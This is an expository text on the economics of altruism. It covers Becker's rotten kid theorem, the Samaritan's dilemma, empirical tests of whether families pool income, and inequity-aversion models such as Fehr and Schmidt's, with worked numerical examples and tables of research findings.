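Suppose the child can act before the parent decides on the gift. The child could sell the parent's bicycle, worth 15, for 6. That would leave the parent with 85 and the child with 26, a total of 111. The parent would then give the child 11, keeping 74 and bringing the child up to 37. The child would have had 40 without the sale, so even a selfish child leaves the bicycle alone. The same child will give up 6 to do the parent a favour worth 15, because the total then rises to 129 and the child ends up with 43.

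*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets out the proof as a two-stage game. It assumes that there is one consumption good, that each child cares only about their own consumption, and that the head of the family is rich enough to give something to every child whatever the children do. It also assumes that each person's consumption is a normal good for the head, meaning that the head wants everyone to consume more when the family is richer.

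In the first stage, family members choose their actions $a$, which determine each person's income $m_i(a)$ and the family's total income $m(a)$. In the second stage, the head picks the best division of that total, in which child $i$ consumes $x_i(m(a))$, and gives the child $x_i(m(a)) - m_i(a)$ to achieve it. A child who looks ahead sees that their consumption depends on their own income only through the family's total. Since $x_i$ rises with that total, each child does best by making it as large as possible.

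Selfish siblings help one another for the same reason. If the parent puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two children, the parent keeps half the total and each child gets a quarter. A daughter who gives up 4 so that her brother gains 12 raises the total by 8, so her own consumption rises by 2. The parent needs no authority to bring this about. Becker pointed out that a parent with dictatorial power over the family's money would choose the same division. He added that the amount of love a family needs is "economized", since one loving member leads all the others to act as if they loved everyone.

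### Who has the last word

Becker did not specify the order in which people act. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1977 that the parent must move last, and cited King Lear, who gave his kingdom away and then had nothing left with which to reward or punish his daughters. If the parent has to give first, the child will sell the bicycle whatever the gift is. A parent who foresees this gives 11, which leaves the parent with 74 and the child with 37. Both would be better off with 80 and 40, but the child cannot make a believable promise not to sell the bicycle.

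James Buchanan had given the opposite advice in 1975. In his Samaritan's dilemma, an altruist's help tempts the recipient to do less for himself, and the altruist should move first. Suppose the child earns the 20 in an unpleasant job, and having to work makes consumption 30 per cent less enjoyable. If the child refuses to work, the family has only 100 and the parent gives the child 33.3. If the child works, the parent gives 20 and the child consumes 40, but the job makes this worth only 28, so the child stays at home. The parent's generosity works like a heavy tax on earnings, because each unit the child earns reduces the gift by two thirds of a unit.

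A parent who could commit in advance to a gift of 20 would do better. The child would then take the job, because having 40 with the job is worth 28 to the child, compared with 20 without it. The table lists what the parent and child consume in each case.

| Child's decision | Parent gives first | Parent gives last |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell the parent's bicycle | Sells it: 74 and 37 | Leaves it alone: 80 and 40 |
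| Whether to do the unpleasant job | Works: 80 and 40 | Refuses: 66.7 and 33.3 |

Dijkstra's *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (2007) gives the general conditions behind this pattern. An altruist who moves first can reach their preferred outcome if and only if a selfish person's action affects, on balance, only that person's own payoff. The job meets this condition and the bicycle doesn't. An altruist who moves last can reach it if and only if the selfish person can't change how much the altruist must give up to raise that person's payoff. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* adds that the dilemma arises only when help is a substitute for the recipient's own effort. Help such as paying for a course, which is useful only to someone who makes an effort, doesn't have this drawback.

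Saving creates a similar problem, as Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1988 and Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman in 1990. Suppose the child has 40 to spend over two periods and values consumption in each equally. The parent has 80 to spend or give to the child in the second period. The parent's gift shrinks by two thirds of whatever the child saves, so the child spends all 40 in the first period. The parent then gives the child 26.7 and keeps 53.3. If the child had consumed 33 in each period instead, the parent would have had 54, and both would have been better off.

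Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak (2003) found what Bergstrom calls a "dramatic failure" of the theorem in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move to another city or have a child. Suppose a move would raise the family's income from 120 to 150, but the selfish member, who receives a third of it, would enjoy consumption 30 per cent less in the new city. This person would receive 50 after moving, which would be worth only 35 to them, compared with 40 if they stayed, so they refuse. If the head kept 92 after the move and handed over 58, worth 40.6 to the selfish member, both would be better off than if they had stayed. But once they had moved, the head would want to give only 50, so the selfish member couldn't rely on a promise of 58.

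### Bergstrom's condition

The theorem fails in these cases because the child's action changes the parent's cost of raising the child's utility. One more unit of utility costs the parent one unit of money if the child refuses the job and stays at home, but $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, if the child works.

Now suppose the job instead feels like losing a flat 12 units of consumption, however much the child consumes. The job is about as bad as before, since a 30 per cent loss is also 12 units when the child consumes 40. But the parent now responds to the child's sacrifice by raising the gift from 20 to 28. The child consumes 48, which is worth 36 after subtracting the 12. This is more than the 33.3 available at home, so a selfish child takes the job.

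In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Bergstrom showed that the theorem needs conditional transferable utility. For any given set of actions, plot every combination of utilities that the head could bring about by dividing up the money. Utility is conditionally transferable if the outer boundaries of these sets are parallel straight lines, so that a change of actions can move the boundary inwards or outwards but can't tilt it. The most general utility function with this property is

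$$u_i = A(a)\,x_i + B_i(a)$$

where $x_i$ is the amount that person $i$ spends on consumption. The factor $A(a)$ is how much a unit of money is worth, and may depend on what everyone does, but has to be the same for every member of the family. The term $B_i(a)$ covers the pleasures and pains that person $i$ gets from the actions themselves, and can differ from person to person. The flat loss of 12 is a $B_i$ term. The 30 per cent loss violates the condition because it lowers the value of money for the child only. If a barking dog made everyone's consumption 10 per cent less enjoyable, $A$ would fall to 0.9 for the whole family and the theorem would survive.

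Adding up the utilities gives

$$\sum_i u_i = A(a)\,m(a) + \sum_i B_i(a)$$

Each child gains when this sum rises, provided the head treats every child's utility as a normal good. The children therefore maximise the sum rather than money income alone, and consider the trouble they cause one another.

Later papers relaxed the condition slightly. Bergstrom's form implies that an extra unit of money is worth as much to a rich child as to a poor one. Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, allow money to be worth less as a child gets richer. But they require the parent to treat the children's utilities as substitutes, so that if one child's happiness becomes more expensive to provide, the parent provides more of the others'. This holds for a parent who adds up the children's utilities but gives less weight to further gains for those already well off.

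Richard Cornes and Emilson Silva argued in 1999 that the theorem holds for almost any preferences when children contribute to something the whole family shares, such as a garden. Chiappori and Werning (2002), in *Comment on "Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection"*, showed that this argument works only if every child contributes, which almost never happens. If two children prefer different sizes for the shared garden, at least one contributes nothing and the outcome is inefficient. The theorem does hold when the children have identical tastes and the parent treats them alike.

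### Do families pool their income?

Income neutrality is easier to test than the theorem, because the test doesn't require knowing how much parents care. With a weight of $w$ in place of 0.5, the gift in the logarithmic example is

$$G = \frac{w\,y_p - y_k}{1+w}$$

An extra dollar for the parent raises the gift by $w/(1+w)$, and one dollar less for the child raises it by $1/(1+w)$. These add up to 1 for any weight $w$, so if a dollar moves from the child to a parent who is giving, the gift should rise by a dollar.

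*Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1992) tested a broader version on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that keeps interviewing children after they leave home. If altruism links the households of an extended family, each household's consumption should depend on the whole family's resources, so households with higher incomes shouldn't consume more than their relatives in the same year. The data strongly contradicted this. A household with 10 per cent more income than its relatives spent about 2.4 per cent more on food. According to the 1989 working paper of the same title, the result also held among only rich parents with poor children, where one would most expect gifts.

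Food is a necessity, so spending on it may be a poor guide to people's standard of living. Choi, McGarry and Schoeni (2016), in *Consumption and the extended family*, repeated the test after the survey began asking about most other kinds of spending. The table compares households within a family and gives the percentage difference in consumption associated with a 1 per cent difference in a household's own income. The last column makes the same comparison for changes over two years. If neutrality held, every figure would be zero.

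| Years | Spending covered | Effect of income level | Effect of income change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1985 | Food | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1999–2011 | Food | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| 1999–2011 | Food, housing, transport, health, education and child care | 0.358 | 0.100 |
| 2005–2011 | Nearly all spending | 0.405 | 0.128 |

Broader measures of spending therefore make the failure larger. Choi and colleagues also tested whether relatives' incomes affect a household's spending at all. Using a measure that covers nearly all spending, they estimated the combined effect of current and past income at 0.526 for a household's own income and 0.083 for its relatives'. The effect of relatives' income need not reflect generosity, because a person with rich siblings probably has good prospects too. When they looked at changes in income over four years, relatives' income had about a tenth of the effect of a household's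 own, and that effect was at best marginally significant.

Neutrality applies only to parents who are giving, and these comparisons include many who are not. In *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1995; published 1997) therefore studied gifts from parents who were giving. They allowed for uncertainty about the future, limits on borrowing, and differences between families in how much parents care. When a dollar moved from a child to the parents, the gift rose by less than 13 cents, rather than the full dollar that neutrality implies.

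### Could altruistic parents fail the test?

McGarry (2000), in *Testing Parental Altruism*, argued that altruistic parents could fail this test if they learn from their children's current incomes. A parent whose daughter has a bad year may expect more bad years and save some money for later gifts, which makes the present gift smaller. McGarry proved that, under reasonable assumptions, moving a dollar of income from child to parent increases the gift by between zero and a dollar, and that the increase is smaller the more parents can learn about next year's income from this year's. In American survey data, she found that a child's income two years earlier helped to predict gifts even after accounting for current income, as expected if parents are learning.

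Learning explains why gifts fall by less than a dollar for each dollar moved from parent to child, but a fall of only 13 cents is harder to explain. In the logarithmic example, suppose the parent has 200 to last two periods and the child earns 20 in each, so the parent gives 20 each time. If 10 moves from the parent to the child in the first period, and the parent concludes that the child will also earn 10 more in the second, the first gift falls by 8.3 instead of 10. With more periods the fall is smaller, but never below 6.7. So with these preferences, gifts fall by at least 67 cents per dollar even if the parent is certain the change will last.

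A parent may also care about what the child buys. Becker called things that a parent wants a child to have, such as education or housing, merit goods. Money given for a merit good has the same effect as cash as long as the child also spends some of their own money on it. If the parent pays for all of it, neutrality fails, and moving income from the parent to the child makes the child consume less of the merit good and more of everything else. A parent who pays all of a daughter's tuition has no reason to cut the payment by a dollar because she earned a dollar more.

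The main rival explanation is exchange, in which parents pay children for visits, help and attention. When a child's income rises, the parent has to pay more for each hour of the child's time and so buys fewer hours, which means the total payment can rise or fall. The usual finding that poorer children receive more therefore fits both motives. McGarry noted that the one-for-one test had been the only way to tell the two apart, so if altruists can fail it, a failure is not evidence for exchange.

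### Newer evidence on gifts

Banking and tax records now let researchers track how parents respond when a child's income falls. *Bailing out the Kids* (Andersen, Johannesen and Sheridan, 2020) studied transfers between accounts at Denmark's largest retail bank. Family and friends replaced about 7 cents of each additional dollar lost by young adults in the poorest tenth of the income distribution, 4 cents in the next tenth, and almost nothing from the fourth tenth up. These figures include both money and the value of moving back in with parents. Parents provided most of the help, and high-income parents replaced four times as much as low-income ones.

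Altruism would explain why help goes mainly to the poorest children and comes mainly from the richest parents, but 7 cents is very little. A giving parent in the logarithmic example replaces $1/(1+w)$ of a child's loss, which is at least half for any weight up to 1. The 7-cent average includes parents who give nothing, and it leaves out cash and bills that parents pay directly. Simple altruism also doesn't easily explain the timing. Transfers rose sharply after a job loss and returned to normal within months, although the child's income stayed low for much longer. Parents seem to have reacted more to the bad news than to the child's continuing need.

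Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2025), in *Insuring Labor Income Shocks*, found much more help in Norway. They inferred gifts from changes in parents' savings, which also captures rent or other bills paid on a child's behalf. They estimated that parents offset 43 per cent of a temporary loss in a child's earnings and 27 per cent of a persistent one. Parents drew on their savings after a temporary loss but saved more after a persistent one, apparently to pay for later gifts, as McGarry's argument predicts. Their savings did not change when a child's earnings rose, which makes sense if most parents were giving nothing to begin with and so had no gift to cut.

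Schaller and Eck (2025), in *Family Support During Hard Times*, found that parents' gifts to adult children fall sharply after the parents lose wealth or earnings, particularly in families with little wealth. But Altonji and Villanueva, in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimate that American parents pass on only about 2 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources in gifts and 2 to 3 cents in bequests, whereas the parent with a weight of 0.5 would pass on 33 cents. Transfers that are small on average can still matter a great deal for particular purchases. Brandsaas (2025), in *Illiquid Homeownership and the Bank of Mom and Dad*, estimates that parental transfers account for 13 percentage points of homeownership among young American households, or 27 per cent of the total.

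Together, the data contradict the idea that a family spends from a single pool, which Becker needed for his claims about public debt, but they are consistent with parental altruism. A parent with a weight of 0.5 and an income of 80 gives nothing to a child who earns 50, but would start giving if the child's income fell below 40. Above that level, parent and child consume as two selfish households would. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, similarly accepts that people in families care about one another, but argues that Becker's most striking conclusions rest on further assumptions that lack empirical support. Pollak judges that the evidence is against one of these, the assumption that it makes no difference whether the husband or the wife receives the income.

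The rotten kid theorem is weakened more, because it depends on how strongly the parent reacts. In the bicycle example, the sale cuts the gift by 9, which is more than the child's gain of 6. If the parent reacted only 13 per cent as strongly, the gift would fall by about 1.2, so the child would be 4.8 better off and would sell the bicycle.

Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, tested the theorem in a laboratory with parents and their children. Players could keep their money or contribute it to a pool that benefited their whole group. Both parents and children contributed more when grouped with their own family than with strangers, but the children did not contribute enough to maximise their family's income. In an earlier version of the study, described in *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, children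 gave less than parents and generally contributed less as the game went on. Perhaps the sums were too small for parents to adjust pocket money afterwards, as the second stage of Becker's argument requires. The children's extra generosity towards relatives would then have come from their own affection, which the theorem does not require.

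## What changes when concern depends on who is ahead?

Becker's parent puts the same weight on a child whether the child is richer or poorer than the parent. But a constant weight can't explain someone who gives money away in a dictator game and rejects a low offer in an ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that the sign of the weight depends on who is ahead. A person who dislikes inequality welcomes gains to someone poorer than themselves and resents gains to someone richer.

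For $n$ people with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the corrected utility of person $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how much $i$ dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ how much $i$ dislikes being ahead. Dividing by $n-1$ keeps these terms from growing just because the group is larger. Every comparison is between $i$ and one other person, so Ana doesn't mind a gap between her brother and Clara.

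Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta_i$ is at least 0, below 1, and no greater than $\alpha_i$. They rule out a $\beta_i$ of 1 because they consider it implausible that a person would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on $\alpha_i$. Someone with an $\alpha_i$ of 4 will pay 1 dollar to make a person who is ahead lose 1.25 dollars.

With two people, collecting the terms gives

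$$U_i = \begin{cases}(1-\beta_i)\,x_i + \beta_i\,x_j & \text{if } i \text{ is ahead}\\ (1+\alpha_i)\,x_i - \alpha_i\,x_j & \text{if } i \text{ is behind}\end{cases}$$

Inequity aversion is therefore a weighted sum in which the other person's payoff has a coefficient of $\beta$ when one is ahead and $-\alpha$ when one is behind. In each case, the coefficients on the two payoffs add up to 1. *Social Preferences*, a review of the field by Fehr and Charness (2024), uses this form to compare several models. If one's own payoff counts as 1 instead, as in the earlier sections, the other person's payoff has a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ when one is ahead and $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ when one is behind. If Ana has an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.6, she puts a weight of 1.5 on the payoff of a poorer person and −0.5 on that of a richer one.

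### Offers and gifts

Suppose a proposer offers Ana a share $s$ of a sum of 1, with $s$ below one half. If she accepts, she is behind by $1-2s$, and her utility is $s - \alpha(1-2s)$. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts only if

$$s \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 1, she rejects any offer below a third of the sum. The threshold is 0.2 for an $\alpha$ of 1/3 and 0.44 for an $\alpha$ of 4, and it never reaches one half. She always accepts an offer of half or more, because the only way she could remove an inequality in her favour is to destroy the whole sum.

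If Ana is the dictator and gives away $s$, her utility is $(1-s) - \beta(1-2s)$ as long as she is ahead. Each unit she gives lowers her own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so giving raises her utility if $\beta$ is above one half and lowers it if $\beta$ is below. Because the function is linear, every unit has the same effect until the shares are equal, so she gives exactly half in the first case and nothing in the second. She never gives more than half, because she would then be behind.

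With these parameters, Ana now splits the money equally as a dictator and rejects low offers as a responder. The model also fits the main facts about ultimatum games. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Offers stayed high even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income.

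The prediction for dictators fails. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 per cent gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half, and the other 60 per cent gave something in between. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite a meta-analysis in which 64 per cent of dictators gave something. Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to let the discomfort of being ahead rise faster as the lead grows. If it is $k(1-2s)^2$, for example, the best gift is

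$$s = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{8k}$$

whenever $k$ is above 1/4. A dictator with a $k$ of 0.5 gives a quarter. But this curve makes tiny gaps almost painless, so the dictator never gives exactly half, and many people do. A population that contains both kinds of dictator would fit the data better than either version alone.

### Competition and cooperation

Inequity aversion also reverses the effect of a simple positive weight in the prisoner's dilemma. In the example from the first section, a weight of 0.5 made Ana cooperate if her brother defected and defect if he cooperated. Now suppose she is inequity averse. If he cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and $5 - 5\beta$ by defecting, so she cooperates if $\beta$ is above 0.4. If he defects, cooperating would leave her with nothing and 5 behind, so she defects. Experiments in which one player moves first support this pattern. In two that Fehr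 and Schmidt cite, second movers often cooperated if the first had cooperated, but almost never if the first had defected.

The model's most surprising success is explaining why people who reject unfair offers one-to-one readily accept them in markets. Suppose a proposer offers 3 per cent of a sum to two competing responders, and the offer goes to one chosen at random from those who accept. Ana, who would reject anything below a third if she were alone, expects the other responder to accept. If she refuses, the proposer still gets 97 per cent and the other responder 3 per cent, so her utility is −0.5. If she accepts and is chosen, it is about −0.45. She accepts because refusing can't prevent the inequality and accepting might get her the 3 per cent.

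Competition among proposers has the opposite effect on the division. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a game in four countries in which nine proposers made offers to one responder. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome for any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because a proposer who offers less loses the deal without reducing the inequality. They add that workers, unlike most buyers of goods, can respond to a low wage by working less hard. Employers may therefore pay more than competition requires.

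In a public-goods game, each player can keep their money or contribute it to a pool, and every unit contributed pays $r$ to each member of the group, where $r$ is less than 1. Someone who holds back a unit when everyone else contributes fully gains $1-r$ but moves ahead of all the others, which lowers their utility by $\beta$. They will contribute only if $r + \beta$ is at least 1. One person for whom $r + \beta$ is below 1 is often enough to stop the rest from contributing, since contributors fall behind that person. Across 12 sets of results with 1,042 subjects, 73 per cent contributed nothing in the final round.

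Without punishment, a few selfish players can make everyone stop contributing. But when players could pay to reduce one another's payoffs, about 80 per cent contributed everything. A free rider is ahead of the contributors, so contributors who strongly dislike being behind (those with a high $\alpha$) put a negative weight on the free rider's payoff and will pay to reduce it. Selfish players then contribute to avoid punishment, so a few players with a high $\alpha$ can make everyone cooperate.

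### The dispute over the parameters

To see whether one population could produce all these results, Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of $\alpha$ to match rejections in ultimatum games. The last two columns give the chance that a responder accepts an offer at each threshold and the average payoff of a selfish proposer who makes that offer.

| $\alpha$ | Share of people | Smallest share accepted | Chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer's average payoff |
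|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

Even a selfish proposer should offer a third. Those who offer more reveal something about their $\beta$, and Fehr and Schmidt used the pattern of offers to assign 30 per cent of people a $\beta$ of 0, another 30 per cent a $\beta$ of 0.25, and the remaining 40 per cent a $\beta$ of 0.6. They calculated that 61 per cent of four-person groups would contain people able to enforce full cooperation through punishment, and considered this roughly consistent with the 80 per cent of players who contributed everything.

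Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticized this procedure in 2010. They argued that the ultimatum data placed few limits on the distribution, that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen one that made the model fit the other games, and that Fehr and Schmidt's later papers on contracts used a different distribution. Fehr and Schmidt had called the test "rather crude" in their 1999 paper. They replied that they had been open about how they calibrated the model, that a simplified distribution was adequate for the contract experiments, and that their main predictions hold for a wide range of parameters.

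The critics have a strong case on punishment. An equal offer in the ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's $\beta$ is above 0.5. In the punishment experiment $r$ was 0.4, so enforcers needed a $\beta$ of at least 0.6, exactly the value Fehr and Schmidt picked. A value of 0.55 would have fitted the ultimatum offers equally well, but then no group would have met their condition for cooperation.

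The 61 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that the people who most dislike being behind also most dislike being ahead. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were unrelated, with the same shares of people at each value, only about 24 per cent of groups would qualify. Later evidence favours treating them as unrelated. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between them across 140 pairs of estimates. The reply is stronger for markets, where competition among proposers gives the same outcome whatever the parameters are.

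### Three other ways to set the weight

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. Utility is a function $f_i(x_i, \sigma_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is person $i$'s share of the total, and for a given payoff $i$ is happiest with an equal share, $1/n$. How the rest is divided among the others doesn't matter. If Ana has 5, she is as content when the other two have 9 and 1 as when they have 5 each, because she has a third of the total either way. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, both gaps in the 9–1 split would bother her.

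Fehr and Schmidt think Ockenfels and Bolton's model has a weakness in the punishment game. A contributor who is below the group's average can improve their standing by punishing anybody, so the model gives them no reason to pick the free rider over another contributor. Ockenfels and Bolton also assume that tiny departures from equality cause no discomfort, so in their model a dictator who always wants more money never gives exactly half.

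A model from 2002 drops the dislike of other people's success. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, concluded from their experiments that people want to raise everyone's payoffs, particularly the lowest, more than they want to reduce differences. In the form that Fehr and Charness give,

$$U_i = (1-\gamma)\,x_i + \gamma\left[\delta \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\right]$$

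Here $\gamma$ is the concern for everyone's welfare, and $\delta$ is how far that concern focuses on the worst-off person. With two people, the weight on the other relative to oneself is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma\delta}\ \text{ when ahead}, \qquad \gamma(1-\delta)\ \text{ when behind}$$

If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5, these weights are 2/3 and 1/4. The weight still drops when the other person moves ahead, but it stays positive, so under this formula alone nobody would reject an ultimatum offer. Charness and Rabin use reciprocity to explain why people punish others by rejecting offers. Their subjects became less willing to make sacrifices for people who were unwilling to make any themselves, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour.

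David Levine's 1998 model puts reciprocity into the weight itself. As Capraro and Perc describe it, a person's altruism depends on how altruistic the others are. Levine's formula is

$$U_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i}\frac{a_i + \lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}\,x_j$$

where $a_i$ is person $i$'s own altruism, between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the other person's altruism matters. Suppose Ana has an $a_i$ of 0 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. If a stingy offer convinces her that the proposer is spiteful, with an $a_j$ of −0.9, her weight on that person falls to −0.3. She then rejects 2 out of 10, because accepting would give her $2 - 0.3 \times 8 = -0.4$. She would accept the same offer from someone she believed to be neutral. The weight can never reach 1, however, so Levine's dictators keep everything.

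| Choice | Fehr and Schmidt | Ockenfels and Bolton | Charness and Rabin, without reciprocity | Levine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a low ultimatum offer | If $\alpha$ is high enough | If standing matters enough | Never | If the offer suggests a spiteful proposer |
| Gives exactly half as a dictator | If $\beta$ is above 1/2 | Never | If $\gamma(1+\delta)$ is above 1 | Never |
| Prefers 400 for self and 750 for the other to 400 each | Not if $\alpha$ is positive | No | Yes, if $\gamma$ is positive and $\delta$ below 1 | If the weight on the other is positive |

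An experiment by Sally Blount separates dislike of inequality from dislike of the person who caused it. Some responders knew that the proposer had chosen the offer, and others knew that a random device had. Some rejected unequal offers even from the random device, which supports inequity aversion, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen. Fehr and Schmidt accept that $\alpha$ must therefore differ between the two conditions. They suggest that it partly stands for a reaction to bad intentions, so it would depend on the situation as well as the person.

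### Equality or a larger total?

The choice in the last row of the table was one of 29 games and allocation tasks that Charness and Rabin gave to about 220 undergraduates. Fehr and Charness report that 69 per cent chose 400 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. Selfish people might do the same, since it costs them nothing. But in another version, the students got only 375 when the other person got 750, and half still chose this over 400 each. They gave up 1 for every 14 gained by someone who ended up richer than them, which no one with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would do.

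Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached a similar conclusion in 2004 with about 380 economics and business students. They found a robust desire to increase the group's total payoff, and concluded that inequity aversion mattered only where it coincided with helping the worst-off person. But their subjects may have been unusual. A 2006 study by Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt found that non-economists put substantially more weight on equality relative to the total payoff than economists did.

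Later studies with broader samples found similar results. Rudolf Kerschbamer designed a test in which people choose repeatedly between an equal division and an unequal one that puts them either ahead or behind, at varying cost to themselves. Their choices show whether each weight is positive or negative. The table gives the ranges that Fehr and Charness report for five student samples and for four surveys of the wider population in Denmark, Germany and the United States. Two of the four surveys used the same German panel.

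| Type | Typical weight when ahead | Typical weight when behind | Students | Wider population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Altruistic | Positive | Positive | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality averse | Positive | Negative | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | Negative | Negative | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Charness and Rabin's model therefore describes students better than Fehr and Schmidt's, but a switch of sign is much more common in the wider population. How common is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 23 per cent in Denmark to 68 per cent in Germany. Three further studies, in Denmark and Switzerland, used a statistical procedure to determine the number of types. Each found an altruistic group, an inequality-averse group and a mostly selfish group, and the inequality-averse group was the largest, at 37 to 51 per cent. Fehr and Charness conclude in the 2025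 version of their review that purely selfish people are a minority.

### How large are the parameters, and do they carry over?

Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, giving more weight to the precise ones. They put the average $\alpha$ at 0.47, with a 95 per cent probability that it lies between 0.30 and 0.64, and the average $\beta$ at 0.33, with a corresponding range of 0.27 to 0.40. Correcting for possible publication bias changes these averages to 0.34 and 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt's distribution implies averages of 0.85 and 0.32, so it is about right for $\beta$ but probably overstates how much people dislike being behind. The estimates also give little support to their assumption that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, since $\beta$ was equal or larger in 83 of the 140 pairs.

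A person with the average parameters would reject offers below 24 per cent and give nothing as a dictator, but dictators give away about 20 per cent of the money on average. Some people give nothing and others share equally, so the average parameters are a poor guide to how any one person will behave.

The estimates depend heavily on the type of task. In a later version of the meta-analysis, which Fehr and Charness cite, the average $\alpha$ was 0.73 in games where both players make decisions but only 0.27 in dictator experiments. The first value implies that people reject ultimatum offers below 30 per cent, and the second that they reject only those below 17 per cent. Nunnari and Pozzi take the gap as support for the view that $\alpha$ reflects reciprocity as well as a concern for equality when another player's choices are involved. The average $\beta$ was instead lower in games, at 0.21,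 than in dictator experiments, at 0.39. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people may feel worse about being ahead when they alone are responsible for it.

Fehr and Schmidt had proposed a stricter test, estimating each person's parameters in one game and using them to predict that person's behaviour in others. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran this test in 2011, with the same subjects playing an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma with one player moving first, and a public-goods game. The average $\alpha$ was 1.18 and the average $\beta$ was 0.47. Inequity aversion predicted the behaviour of the group as a whole but was less successful at predicting what each individual would do. This result damages the claim that a person has one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ across situations more than the dispute over calibration does, because the parameters came from the subjects' own choices.

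Adrian Bruhin, Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) had more success with a few broad types and a model that also allows for reciprocity. In one set of their estimates, 40 per cent of people put a coefficient of 0.16 on the payoff of someone ahead of them, 47 per cent put 0.07, and 12 per cent put −0.44. The average is 0.04, close to zero, even though about one person in eight would pay to reduce the payoff of someone ahead. The types were stable over time, and estimating separate parameters for each person improved predictions only slightly.

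### Equal shares of what?

Deciding who is ahead requires a view of what each person ought to have. In most of these experiments, strangers receive money they did nothing to earn, so an equal split is the natural standard. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had people invest money and then decide how to divide the joint proceeds. Each investment returned either two or four times its value, depending on chance. Suppose Ana invests 100 and gets back 400, while her brother invests 50 and gets back 100. The total is 500, and four standards of fairness lead to different divisions of it.

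| Standard | Ana | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the proceeds | 250 | 250 |
| Equal payoffs after subtracting what each invested | 275 | 225 |
| Shares in proportion to investment | 333 | 167 |
| Each keeps what their investment produced | 400 | 100 |

Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 per cent of their subjects favoured equal shares of the proceeds, 38.1 per cent favoured shares in proportion to investment, and 18.4 per cent thought each person should keep what they had produced. They did not include the standard that Fehr and Schmidt's model implies. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, only 22.5 per cent favoured equal shares.

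If Ana keeps 400, she may care a good deal about fairness and believe that 400 is her due. An observer who assumes that fairness means equality will instead infer that she has a low $\beta$. Fehr and Charness think that researchers often make this mistake. It also matters whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt cite interviews in which workers at firms without unions compared their pay only with that of colleagues at the same firm. Fehr and Schmidt also expect a person's aversion to inequality to depend on whether the other person is a friend or a stranger in a business deal.

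## How much more do people count those who are close or similar?

Fehr and Schmidt expected people to treat a friend differently from a stranger, but their model doesn't specify how large the difference is. Quantifying it requires a rule that turns affinity into a weight. The simplest rule is a step function, in which Ana puts one weight on everyone in her own group (the in-group) and a lower weight on everyone else (the out-group).

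Other rules let the weight decline gradually. Ana could rank the people she knows from closest to most distant and give person number $N$ a weight of

$$w(N) = \frac{w_0}{1+kN}$$

where $k$ sets how fast her concern falls. Distance can also mean steps through a network of friends, with a friend at distance 1 and a friend's friend at distance 2. The weight at distance $d$ may then be proportional to $1/d$, or it may shrink by the same factor $\lambda$ at every step, which makes it $\lambda^d$.

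Counting steps treats all friendships as equally close. A finer measure starts from how much two people have to do with each other. Let $i_s(A,B)$ be the importance of the contact that $A$ had with $B$ in week $s$. The affinity of $A$ to $B$ in week $t$ is then

$$\mathrm{aff}_t(A,B) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{t-s}\, i_s(A,B)$$

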